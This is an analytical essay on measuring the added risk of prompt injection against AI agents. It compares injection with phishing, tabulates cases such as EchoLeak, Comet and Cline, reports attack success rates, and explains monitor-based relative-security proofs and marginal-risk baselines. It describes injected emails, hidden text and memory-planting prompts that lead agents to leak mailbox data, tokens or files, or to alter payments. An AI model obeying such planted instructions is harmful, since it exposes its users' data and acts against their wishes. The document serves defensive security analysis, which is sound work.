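An attacker gains a little more when the agent reads several pages together. If someone asks it to compare five vacuum cleaners, one shop's page might lead it to misreport what the other four pages say. Without the agent, the shop could lie about its own product but could not change what a customer read about its rivals' products. Similarly, an email might distort a summary of the whole inbox, for example by making the assistant leave out a warning from the bank. An injection that spoils only the summary of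 its own message adds very little to what the sender could already do.

The risk also depends on what people do with the agent's answer. A false review of a pull request is a nuisance if a maintainer reads the code anyway. But if the project automatically accepts any change the agent approves, a false review lets a stranger change the software.

For the same reason, an agent with no tools may still do harm. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 ready-made components that use AI in automated jobs on GitHub. It distinguishes attacks in which a stranger's text reaches the agent and its tools from attacks in which the agent's answer goes into a later script. In the second kind, the agent only has to write text that causes the script to do damage.

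Some limits on the server can make the attacker's gain small. An agent that runs as one of GitHub's usual checks on an outsider's pull request has no secrets to leak, because GitHub withholds them by default. But this default does not cover every way of starting an agent. The attack on Google's tool came through an issue, and the agent had the project's key.

*GitInject* (2026) recommends letting only a project's members and owners start the agent. Strangers can still open issues, but the agent looks at one only when a member asks it to. Members can often change the project's code already, so many of the people who could still start an attack on their own would gain little from it. The measure is less effective if members routinely pass strangers' issues to the agent without reading them closely, as in the attack on GitHub's Copilot agent. *GitInject* also suggests keeping a project's access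 token out of the files that an agent can read, so that a successful injection can't steal it.

Sometimes an agent gives a stranger an ability that sounds powerful but that the stranger mostly had already. Microsoft observed someone planting hidden instructions in issues on a copy of a large documentation project, where a bot could read the files and open pull requests. Microsoft believes the person was testing which instructions worked before reporting or exploiting them. It says the bot had the tools an intruder would need to plant malware. But on most public projects, anyone can open a pull request, and it has no effect until a maintainer accepts it. The stranger would mainly gain from having the request come from the project's own bot. Maintainers might trust it more, and GitHub might run checks on it with more privileges than it gives to an outsider's request.

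### The cases compared

All the cases in the table are demonstrations except the attack on Cline and the tests on the documentation bot. The summarizer and the invoice agent are invented examples.

| Case | Author could already | Agent could reach | Way out or harmful action | Author's gain | Vendor's rating and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Email an employee | Company mail, files and chats | Image in Copilot's answer | Whatever was in Copilot's context | Critical, 9.3; fixed |
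| Copilot link, June 2026 | Send someone a link | Emails, security codes and files | Web flaws used after one click | The same data | Medium, 6.5; fixed |
| Comet, 2025–26 | Send a calendar invitation | Local files and signed-in accounts | Address of a web page | Private files and possibly passwords | Critical; access to local files blocked |
| AutoJack, 2026 | Publish a web page | Programs on the user's machine | Starting a program | Code execution | Published by Microsoft itself |
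| Copilot Cowork, 2026 | Offer a skill file online | The user's Microsoft 365 files | Images in a message to the user | Copies of recent files | Described by its finders as a design risk; a setting can limit downloads |
| Supabase, 2025 | Write a ticket and read replies | The whole database | Reply in the ticket | Private records | Risk accepted; read-only mode and test data advised |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | Open an issue or pull request | Secrets on the project's server | Comments, logs and proposed changes | Keys and tokens | Critical, 9.4, at Anthropic; a known limitation at GitHub; partial fixes |
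| Azure DevOps, 2026 | Use one of a company's projects | Every project open to the reviewer | Comment on the pull request | Pages from other projects | Acknowledged and assessed |
| Cline, 2026 | Open an issue | A route to the publishing token | Publishing a new version | Software on users' machines | Bot removed within about half an hour of disclosure |
| Documentation bot, 2026 | Open an issue or pull request | The project's files | Opening a pull request | The bot's name and perhaps its privileges | Reported by Microsoft, which does not run the bot |
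| Invoice agent | Send an invoice | Suppliers' bank details | Changing an account number | The next payment | None |
| Summarizer of public pages | Publish a web page | Public pages | A false summary | Little, unless it affects other pages | None |

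## Deceiving an agent compared with deceiving a person

Anyone who can email an agent can usually email its user too. Even a sender with very little access can therefore try phishing, or tricking a person into giving away information, money or a password. A defender of the argument from existing access can therefore say that a stranger who gets an assistant to forward private mail has only found another way to do what was already possible through phishing.

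This is the best version of the argument for content authors, because it includes what the stranger can do through other people as well as what the mail server permits. In some ways the person is a better target than the assistant. An assistant may be able to search a mailbox and send messages, but its user can also approve a payment, read out a security code over the phone or install a program.

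### Prompt injection as social engineering

Social engineering is getting access by deceiving people instead of breaking software. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the comparison. Early injections could be as simple as an order inserted into a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring plain orders, attackers began to add pretexts like those a con artist would use.

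OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a restructuring, mentions a meeting last Thursday and lists ordinary chores. It also tells any AI assistant reading it that it has permission to collect an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked 50 percent of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new employee. This rate covers only one email and one request, so it is a poor guide to other attacks.

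OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers lie or make threats, and the worker's employer expects a few to succeed, so it limits how much any worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person would face in the agent's job and applying them to the agent. The comparison works well when an agent takes over a worker's job under the same limits, because a customer who fools the agent then gets a refund they might have talked the worker into.

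OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, but it also wrote that the agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the security threat surface" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison with scams misleading. It is at least incomplete, because an email assistant usually works alongside its user, which gives the attacker two readers to deceive, each with different weaknesses.

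### Where the agent is easier to deceive

A phishing email works only if the reader does something, such as clicking a link or typing a password. An assistant may act as soon as it reads the message, as in EchoLeak, where the employee didn't click anything. But whether the assistant reads the message often depends on what the user asks for.

The attacker can also write for the assistant alone, using text hidden from the person, who then has no chance to become suspicious of it. Defenders can strip hidden text before it reaches the assistant, but this doesn't stop a message like the restructuring email if its text is in plain view.

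People differ from each other more than copies of a model do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarizes it. That is the worst case, because the same model can respond differently to the same text on different occasions. An injection that works 5 percent of the time would compromise about 50 of those thousand agents. The attacker can also test the email beforehand on their own copy of the product.

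An injection that works on one model may not work on another company's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) took injections that had worked on a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2 percent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They surrounded the request with near-gibberish that a program had tuned to one model. Persuasive text in ordinary language may carry over better.

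Repeated attempts are also less risky for the attacker when the target is an agent. A person who gets fifteen odd emails in a week will probably mention them to a colleague, but an assistant that starts each task afresh won't remember the earlier ones. The company may still notice the attempts if it monitors what its agents read. Finally, an assistant can search a mailbox and send off what it finds within seconds, even in the middle of the night, which leaves little time for anyone to reconsider or call the IT department.

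### Where the agent is harder to deceive

Unlike a person, an agent does not get tired or worry about annoying the boss. Strong models have also become hard to pressure. Hofer and colleagues found that fake urgent orders from an administrator often worked on the small Qwen model at the first try, but GPT-5 tended to ignore them and continue the user's task. The injections that did fool GPT-5 fitted in with the user's request.

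A person may be better placed to catch that kind of deception. The recipient of the restructuring email would know whether there had been a meeting last Thursday. An assistant could check the calendar, but only if it first treated the email as suspect. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human would, but adds that using such a model is not always feasible or worth the cost.

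A company can restrict an agent more tightly than an employee. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from a conversation, a separate check called Safe Url either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. Some employers scan outgoing mail for the same reason, but an attacker who fails by email can still call an employee, who can read a document aloud. The attacker can't do this with an email assistant because it has no phone.

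Attacks on agents can also be easier to investigate than attacks on people. A company can record everything an agent reads and every tool call it makes, and use that record to trace a leak back to the email that caused it, whereas people often can't remember which link they clicked. But the record has to contain the right details, and Copilot Cowork's list of completed actions didn't.

The biggest advantage of agents over people may be that they are easier to fix. Perplexity stopped Comet from opening local files with one change to its code, and users didn't have to learn anything. A developer can also replace a model with one that is much harder to fool, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, whereas employers have tried for years to get a similar improvement from their staff.

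### Field studies of phishing

For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. Some of those who fell for an email were immediately shown training material, a common practice. The training did not make them more resistant, and it may have made them more likely to fall for later emails. A button for reporting suspicious messages worked better, because enough employees used it quickly enough for the company to detect new campaigns early.

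*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with more than 19,500 employees of a large health care organization. The employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

The content of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but about 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, more than half of the employees clicked at least once. A patient attacker therefore has a good chance of deceiving people as well as agents, although each new email gives someone another chance to report it.

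### Attack success rates in current agents

Results for agents vary even more. The table gives Anthropic's September 2026 figures for one model, Claude Fable 5.1, which the company upgraded to Fable 5.2 in November. The extra safeguards are classifiers that inspect what the agent reads. In the browser test, another classifier checks what the agent is about to do.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | With extra safeguards |
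|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | People in public competitions | 0.1% | 1.0% estimated within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Coding, earlier attacker | A program trained on the test scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 within 200 attempts | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same kind of program with longer training | 56.87% | 38 of 40 within 200 attempts | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 |
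| Operating a computer by its screen | A program optimized on the test scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 within 200 attempts | No change |
| Using a browser | Professional testers who had practiced on an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 within 10 attempts | 0% |

The first row comes from public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models. Gray Swan, working with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and with model developers, selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. Models targeted in the competitions tend to score worse because people tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targeted.

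Of the models from other developers in Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best on this benchmark, at 9.2 percent within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent. GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Anthropic published these figures, did slightly better than Gemini on a nearly identical set of attacks.

The two coding rows used the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but a better-trained attacking program raised the success rate about sixfold. When a request looks as if it might involve hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 64 percent of the requests in the harder test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success was against the older model. The higher success rate is still the relevant one for customers, because they get both models.

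Anthropic calls its threat model for these tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker practices on the test scenarios themselves and gets hundreds of tries, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent, and each attempt raises the risk of detection.

More attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. VentureBeat reports that in a test where Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a computer by its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, the success rate would have reached 78.6 percent by about the eighth. Attacks evidently failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others.

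Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study designed to be closer to ordinary office work. They paired 20 everyday tasks, such as looking up an event in a calendar, with harmful actions an attacker might want, such as sending an email, making 80 pairs. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. To write the injections, they had one model propose a text, test it on the target and use the response to try again.

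The small Qwen model carried out the attacker's action in about 45 percent of attempts and GPT-5 in about 5 percent. But 30 percent of the pairs succeeded against GPT-5 at least once in four separate runs of the search, when the attacker wrote general-purpose injections without knowing the user's exact task. These injections failed completely on travel bookings, which the attacker had not practiced on. They also depended on a capable attacker, as success against GPT-5 fell from 4.7 to 0.4 percent when the weaker GPT-5-mini wrote them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these rates are more useful for showing what an attacker needs than for judging today's agents.

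### Why the two kinds of rate cannot be divided

Dividing an agent's attack success rate by a workplace click rate is not a reliable way to measure how much safer or more dangerous the agent is, because the result varies widely with which of the figures above are used. Comparing the 0.1 percent from the Gray Swan benchmark with the vacation email's 31 percent would make the agent about 300 times harder to fool than a person, while comparing the 57 percent from the harder coding test with the password email's 2 percent would make it almost 30 times easier.

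One problem is that the two rates measure different events. A click is an early step in a phishing attack, and someone who clicks may still close the page without typing anything. The agent tests generally count an attack as successful only when the agent has done what the attacker wanted.

Tests on people and tests on agents also differ. Employers send everybody the same test email, which they normally let through their own spam filter. Developers test agents with attacks that have already worked on other models or that a program has refined over many rounds. In Anthropic's browser test, the agent always encounters the injection, while a person may never open the email.

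A fair experiment would give the same attackers the same goal, time and budget against people and AI agents. Suppose a company plants a harmless decoy document in several thousand mailboxes. It randomly assigns the mailboxes to people working alone, people with an AI assistant, and AI assistants that process the mail unattended. Attackers who know only the email addresses then try to steal the decoy. They may write a different message for each group, since an email that fools a person may not be the best one for an agent. The same spam filter applies to every group.

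The company would count how often the decoy left the mailbox, how long it took and whether anyone noticed. It would also have to track how much ordinary work got done, because an assistant that refused every request would look perfectly safe. Comparing people with and without an assistant would come closest to measuring added risk.

Such an experiment would need many attackers writing independently. If one email fooled a thousand copies of the same assistant, the researchers would have learned about only one email and one model. Counting this as a thousand separate observations would make the result look much more certain than it was. They would also have to repeat the experiment whenever the model changed, which now happens every few months.

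### Injections found in use

Some of the best evidence of injections in ordinary use comes from marketing. Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in, with instructions to write a summary and to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free tools make such buttons easy to produce.

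Microsoft treats these 50 cases as attempts, which may not all have succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behavior reported earlier. Unlike ordinary advertising, a memory that a company successfully plants can influence the assistant's later answers on other subjects without the user knowing why. The user has to click first, but the text then arrives as the user's own request, so a defense that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted would miss it. Users can usually find and delete such memories in the assistant's settings.

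Criminals have begun to write phishing emails that target both a person and their AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one that the security company Barracuda analyzed in October. It looked like internal mail and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past the filters. It carried a password-protected attachment that led to malware or a theft of login details, along with hidden text meant to make the assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. The assistant did not need any dangerous tools, because its role in the attack was to persuade the user to open the email.

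Barracuda also describes an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task. An employee would still have to make the payment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the October campaign was, and its examples show what attackers tried to do but do not establish that anyone lost money.

OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but the attack on Cline's users succeeded. Other successful attacks may well have gone unreported, since a victim may never learn that an assistant sent something out, and companies have little reason to publicize it.

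### One email for two readers

Barracuda's example shows that the phishing argument tacitly assumes an attacker must choose between deceiving the person and deceiving the agent. Let p be the chance that an email gets the attacker a certain document by deceiving the person, and q the chance that it does so by deceiving the agent. If the attacker can try only one, the agent raises the chance of getting the document by q − p when q is larger than p, and doesn't change it otherwise.

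If one email can try both, and the two chances are independent, the attacker succeeds with probability p + q − pq. Without the assistant, the probability was p, so the assistant adds

q × (1 − p).

Suppose the chance of fooling the person, p, is 10 percent and the chance of fooling the assistant, q, is 1 percent. An attacker who could try only one would write to the person, so the assistant would add no risk. An attacker who can try both raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, nearly all of q. In that case, being able to phish the person does little to reduce the risk the assistant adds, even though the person is ten times easier to fool.

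In practice, the two chances are probably not independent. If hidden text leads the assistant to call a phishing email urgent, the user is more likely to open it, which raises p. An assistant that notices the suspicious attachment and warns the user lowers p. If the warnings prevent more thefts than the injections cause, the user is safer with the assistant than without it.

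## Choosing what to compare the attack with

Added risk can only be measured against a baseline, and people who argue about an attack often have different baselines in mind without noticing. For example, a security researcher can say that prompt injection adds risk to an email assistant while the assistant's maker says the assistant reduces risk, and both can be right if they are using different baselines.

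### Three baselines for an email assistant

Under the other-options baseline, the attacker can't use this attack but can do anything else possible today, such as phishing the user or logging in with a stolen password. Under the reference-agent baseline, the user has the same agent with the same tools, but the agent never obeys text written by strangers. Under the no-agent baseline, a person does the same work by hand or with ordinary software.

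Suppose a stranger wants a contract that is somewhere in a person's mailbox and can make one attempt to get it. The person's assistant can search old messages and send new ones. Before the person had the assistant, a phishing email would have got the contract 10 percent of the time. The assistant flags suspicious messages, so phishing now works 6 percent of the time. An injection works 1 percent of the time. These figures are hypothetical, but they give three different answers:

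| Baseline | Chance of theft in the baseline | Chance with the attack possible | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other options | 6%, by phishing | 6%, because the stranger would still choose phishing | None |
| Reference agent, counting only what the agent sends | 0% | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| No agent | 10%, by phishing | 6% | −4 percentage points |

If the stranger could try both methods in one email, the injection would add 0.94 points to their other options, and the person would still be about 3 points safer than without the assistant.

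The other-options result also depends on who is attacking. A former business partner who still knows the mailbox password gains nothing from an injection, but a stranger might. The reference-agent result is the same for both, because it counts only what the agent does.

The answers can also differ when the assistant is doing its job. Suppose it shares its user's free times with anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger who uses an injection to get those times learns nothing that a polite request wouldn't have revealed, so the added risk is zero under both the other-options and reference-agent baselines. But with no agent, the user would answer their own mail and might ignore the stranger. Compared with that baseline, the assistant reveals more, even without an injection.

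Each baseline suits a different decision. A software maker with a long list of flaws to fix can use the other-options baseline to find the ones that add to what attackers can already do. Someone designing a defense against prompt injection needs the reference agent, because it behaves as the real agent would with a perfect defense. A company deciding whether to install the assistant should compare it with having no agent.

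The dispute over trusted folders was partly a mismatch of this kind. The makers of coding agents compared an attack through the agent with one through the build script, which the attacker could also use. Immersive Labs compared it with a maintainer who reads a stranger's code before running it, which is closer to the no-agent baseline. OpenAI's comparison of an agent to a customer service worker is also closer to that baseline.

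*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends comparing a process that uses AI with an equivalent or nearly equivalent process that doesn't. It also suggests starting with no AI and introducing it one step at a time, until AI does every step where that is feasible. For an email assistant, this would separate the risk of letting it read mail from the risk of letting it send replies. The comparison is harder when nobody would have done the work by hand. A company that has an agent read 50,000 old support tickets might otherwise have left them unread, in which case any prompt injections in them would have had no effect.

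"Without AI" can also describe the attacker's tools instead of the victim's. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a baseline in which attackers make no significant use of AI. Attackers' use of AI also affects the other-options baseline. If they use models to write better phishing emails, their other options improve, so an injection would add less risk under that baseline, although nobody would be safer.

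### Why noninterference is too strict

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an exact mathematical definition of the reference-agent baseline. An obvious candidate for such a definition is noninterference, which computer scientists have used since the 1980s. A system has this property if nothing an outsider sees depends on the system's secret data. An assistant fails this test if it runs twice with the same emails from a stranger but different private data, and the stranger could see any difference between the runs.

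Suppose Alice has told her assistant to answer meeting requests by saying when she is free. In one run she is free on Tuesday, and in the other on Thursday. A stranger who asks for a meeting gets a different answer in each run, so the assistant fails the test even though it did what Alice wanted. An assistant that never told outsiders anything would pass, but it would be of little use to Alice.

Designers can relax noninterference with a policy that lists what the system may release. Dongol objects that someone has to write this policy for each task, and that it describes what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that systems that track information flow often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine this relaxation most closely.

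A simpler test, which fails an agent whenever it obeys an injected instruction, also gives the wrong answer for Alice's assistant. A stranger might inject an instruction to send Alice's free times, which the assistant would have sent anyway in reply to a genuine meeting request.

### Relative security

Dongol considers agents that make a plan before they read any untrusted text. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed series of steps. The model carries out the steps that need a model, such as summarizing an email, while separate software called a monitor allows or refuses each tool call. An injection can make the model attempt a call outside the plan. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text.

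A leak is a pair of runs, r₁ and r₂, with different secrets, s₁ and s₂. In both runs the attacker does the same things but sees something different:

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has is also a leak of the reference agent. That is, if an attacker can tell s₁ from s₂ by using the real agent, some attacker must also be able to tell them apart by using the reference agent, starting with the same memory and trusted data. The attacker may send the reference agent different emails from the ones that worked on the real agent, so an injection can be compared with an honest request.

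Dongol applies the criterion to 25 small example agents, three of which show how it works.

In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. It also has a tool for opening web pages, which the plan never uses. A stranger's email makes the model open a page on the stranger's website with the account number in the address. If Alice had a different account number, the website would receive a different request, so the stranger can tell the two numbers apart. The reference agent never opens a page, whatever the email contains, so the stranger learns nothing from it. The real agent fails because it has a leak that the reference agent does not.

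In Meeting Reply, Alice lets the agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A stranger who hasn't asked for one injects an instruction to send the calendar, and the agent obeys. The stranger can now distinguish Alice's calendar from other possible calendars. But the reference agent would have sent the same calendar in reply to a genuine request, so the real agent passes the test for this injection.

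In Reset Code, the agent is the same, except that it can also see a private code for resetting a password. A stranger injects an instruction to include the code in the reply. No email would make the reference agent send the code, so the real agent fails. The agent also obeys the stranger in Meeting Reply, but there the stranger gets nothing that an honest email could not have got.

The criterion does not measure how much work the attacker saves. Suppose an agent's job is to tell strangers whether they have guessed a four-digit PIN correctly, and an injection makes it reveal the whole PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart. An honest guesser might need thousands of emails, while the attacker needs one, so this would fail the test for equivalent access, which requires the older route to take no more effort. Dongol gives a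 similar example and defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, that rejects it. This version requires that the emails sent to the reference agent not depend on the secrets.

### When the monitor has to withdraw tools

Leaky Summariser needs its web tool, if at all, only before it reads the email, so the monitor can withdraw the tool at that point. Dongol calls this a fence. The model may still attempt the injected call, but the monitor refuses it, so the stranger sees nothing.

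The fence theorem generalizes this. It says that any plan that runs to completion is relatively secure under these conditions:

1. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call.
2. Nothing gives those tools back later in the run.
3. Each injection produces a single tool call.
4. The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing does not depend on a secret or on the monitor's answers.
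5. The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing or any refused calls.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the reference agent waits. When the real agent carries out a step of the plan, the reference agent does the same. The attacker therefore sees the same messages from both. Dongol checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

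The monitor has to withdraw the tools no later than the first untrusted read because the model may obey an email at any time after reading it. Three of Dongol's examples place the fence differently in a plan for an agent that can send messages:

| Example | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, withdraw the tool | The secret, before the tool is gone |
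| Middle Fence | Read the email, withdraw the tool, read a secret | Anything private already in the agent's memory |
| Early Fence | Withdraw the tool, then read the email | Nothing |

The third condition, a single tool call, also matters because an injection that could change the agent's stored values might replace an ordinary reply with a secret, which the plan would then send. The fence would not stop this, because the monitor has to allow the plan's own messages.

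Restricting an agent's tools can prevent it from doing useful work. For example, an assistant that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't reply to that email. Relative security does not measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that refused every call would always pass the relative security test, so designers have to check separately that the agent still does its job.

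One way around this is to ask the user for approval. If Alice's approval permits whatever message comes next, an injection can use it to send a different message first. If she approves the exact text, the monitor can refuse anything different. An attacker who can observe the timing might still learn whether an injected message matched the approved one, though this leak seems minor for most people. For an agent that handles one email after another, Dongol proposes restoring the withdrawn tools only after clearing everything the model has retained from earlier emails.

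### What relative security does not cover

Dongol's definitions cover leaks but not hijacking, in which an injection makes an agent do something harmful without revealing anything. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details on a stranger's instructions could therefore pass the test. An analyst can still use the reference-agent baseline informally by asking whether the agent would have made that change without obeying the stranger's text.

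The theorem also doesn't cover probabilities. It assumes the worst about the model, so a model that follows one injection in 10,000 gets the same result as one that follows them all. For the same reason, spotlighting fails unless we assume that the model respects the marks on untrusted text. This approach can't provide the success rates that a company would want when comparing two models.

The most serious limit of this comparison is that it doesn't work when the model chooses every call. In the usual agent loop, the model decides what to do next after reading each tool result, so there is no plan to give the reference agent. Most of the coding and browser agents in real attacks work this way. As a rough substitute, testers can run the same task with and without the injected text and compare the tool calls. But the calls may vary between runs even without an injection, and the test covers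 only the injections the testers tried.

The theorem also depends on assumptions about the surrounding software. One is that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can see. EchoLeak broke this assumption because Copilot's answer contained an image that the browser tried to load. Another is that strangers can't write to sources the agent trusts, so Dongol notes that a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source.

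A designer can't establish relative security by checking tools one at a time. Leaky Summariser passes if it can only read the inbox or only open web pages, but it leaks when it can do both. Taking away a tool can also make a passing agent fail. Suppose an agent plans to send a report to a stranger, and an injection makes it leak the same report through a web address. The agent passes because the reference agent reveals the report too. If the monitor blocks the planned message but not the web address, the reference agent reveals nothing and the real agent fails, although the stranger learns no more than before.

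### Marginal risk and existing defenses

The most influential framework for this kind of comparison comes from a debate about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observed that critics often described what a criminal could do with such a model without asking what the criminal could do already. A model might give accurate information about dangerous germs, for example, but so might a web search. They proposed six steps for working out the marginal risk, and most of the steps also apply to an attack on an agent:

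| Step | Application to the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have | A stranger who can send email and wants something in the mailbox |
| Describe the existing risk | Phishing and stolen passwords |
| Describe the existing defenses | Spam filters, checks on outgoing mail and the user's own suspicion |
| Look for evidence of added risk | What an injection obtains that phishing would not |
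| Consider how easily defenders could respond | Fewer tools, exact approvals or a fix from the assistant's maker |
| State the uncertainties and assumptions | Which model the assistant uses and what its user may connect to it later |

People arguing about existing access often overlook existing defenses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a spam filter may catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, in which case the old defense also covers the new threat. Only some existing defenses also work against an injection. A check on outgoing mail might block a contract no matter who sends it, but the user's suspicion doesn't help against hidden text.

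The researchers applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six did not show by themselves that open models added risk, though their findings could still be correct. In their own analysis of two threats, the researchers judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and the available defenses were weak. The researchers stated that their judgment about software flaws assumed better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models have become far better at hacking since February 2024, so that judgment needs redoing.

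Kapoor and colleagues mainly compare a technology with the current situation, but their framework allows other baselines, including hypothetical ones. An agent that never obeys strangers is one such hypothetical baseline. They make a similar comparison between open and closed models, and they warn against assuming that the closed models' safeguards work.

A developer can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, but the maker of an agent can often fix it for everyone. Open models and agents also differ in who chooses to use them. Criminals who misuse an open model choose it because it helps them, whereas the victims of prompt injection chose the agent that the attacker exploits. Because these victims could have done without the agent, a baseline without the AI is more useful for agents than for open models.

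*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations of open models still do not compare them systematically with existing alternatives. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't determine how much harm will follow, since people may later modify the model and weaken its safeguards. Agents also change after installation. An assistant that could only read mail in January may be able to make payments by June, and people may not think to repeat the comparison.

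### When each new system becomes existing access

The other-options baseline changes whenever someone installs something new. Suppose a company's email assistant will reliably send contracts to any stranger who injects the right instruction, and the company is considering a second agent with the same weakness. The second agent's seller can truthfully say that it adds no risk, because strangers can already get the contracts through the first, and the seller of a third agent could say the same. Under this baseline, only the first agent counts as adding risk, even though the company's risk is much higher than before it had any agents.

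AI developers face the same problem when they release new models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology available in 2023, from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. Developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which they used. If each new model is compared with the riskiest models already available, every one can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" when developers judge each open release against their own previous one.

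*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models. The idea was that if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a developer might relax its own safeguards without making the world much less safe. One framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes the marginal risk in such a case as "likely low". OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and they stayed stronger than the rival's.

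Williams and colleagues reply that the reasoning holds for deliberate misuse only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both models together. The same conditions would have to hold for the company with two leaky agents. An attacker may not know about the first agent, or may know how to fool only the second. The two may also be more dangerous together. If only one can read contracts and only the other can contact outsiders, an attacker who gets them to exchange messages could steal contracts, which would be impossible with either agent alone.

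A fixed baseline avoids the drift. The company could compare every proposed agent with its systems on, say, January 1, 2026, and so track the total added risk. But a fixed date becomes less useful for deciding what to do next as conditions change. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that fixed standards could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others use weaker safeguards, while moving standards can lead to "risk creep". It considers the choice an open question.

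A company can use both baselines, the moving one to decide which flaw to fix next and the fixed one to decide whether the total added risk has grown too large. This takes more work than using one, but both comparisons need much of the same information.

### Many small increases

A related objection applies even when every comparison is accurate. Suppose a company accepts any change to its agents that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious leak. Over two years it approves 20 changes, each of which creates an independent chance of 0.5 percent. The combined chance is

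1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent,

although each change was well within the limit.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that AI developers can get any increase in risk past a test of added risk by dividing it into smaller steps. If ten developers each add 1 percent in a month, the total rises by about 10 percent. The post suggests that limiting how fast the risk may grow would be better than limiting each step, but says that nobody seems to have proposed such a limit.

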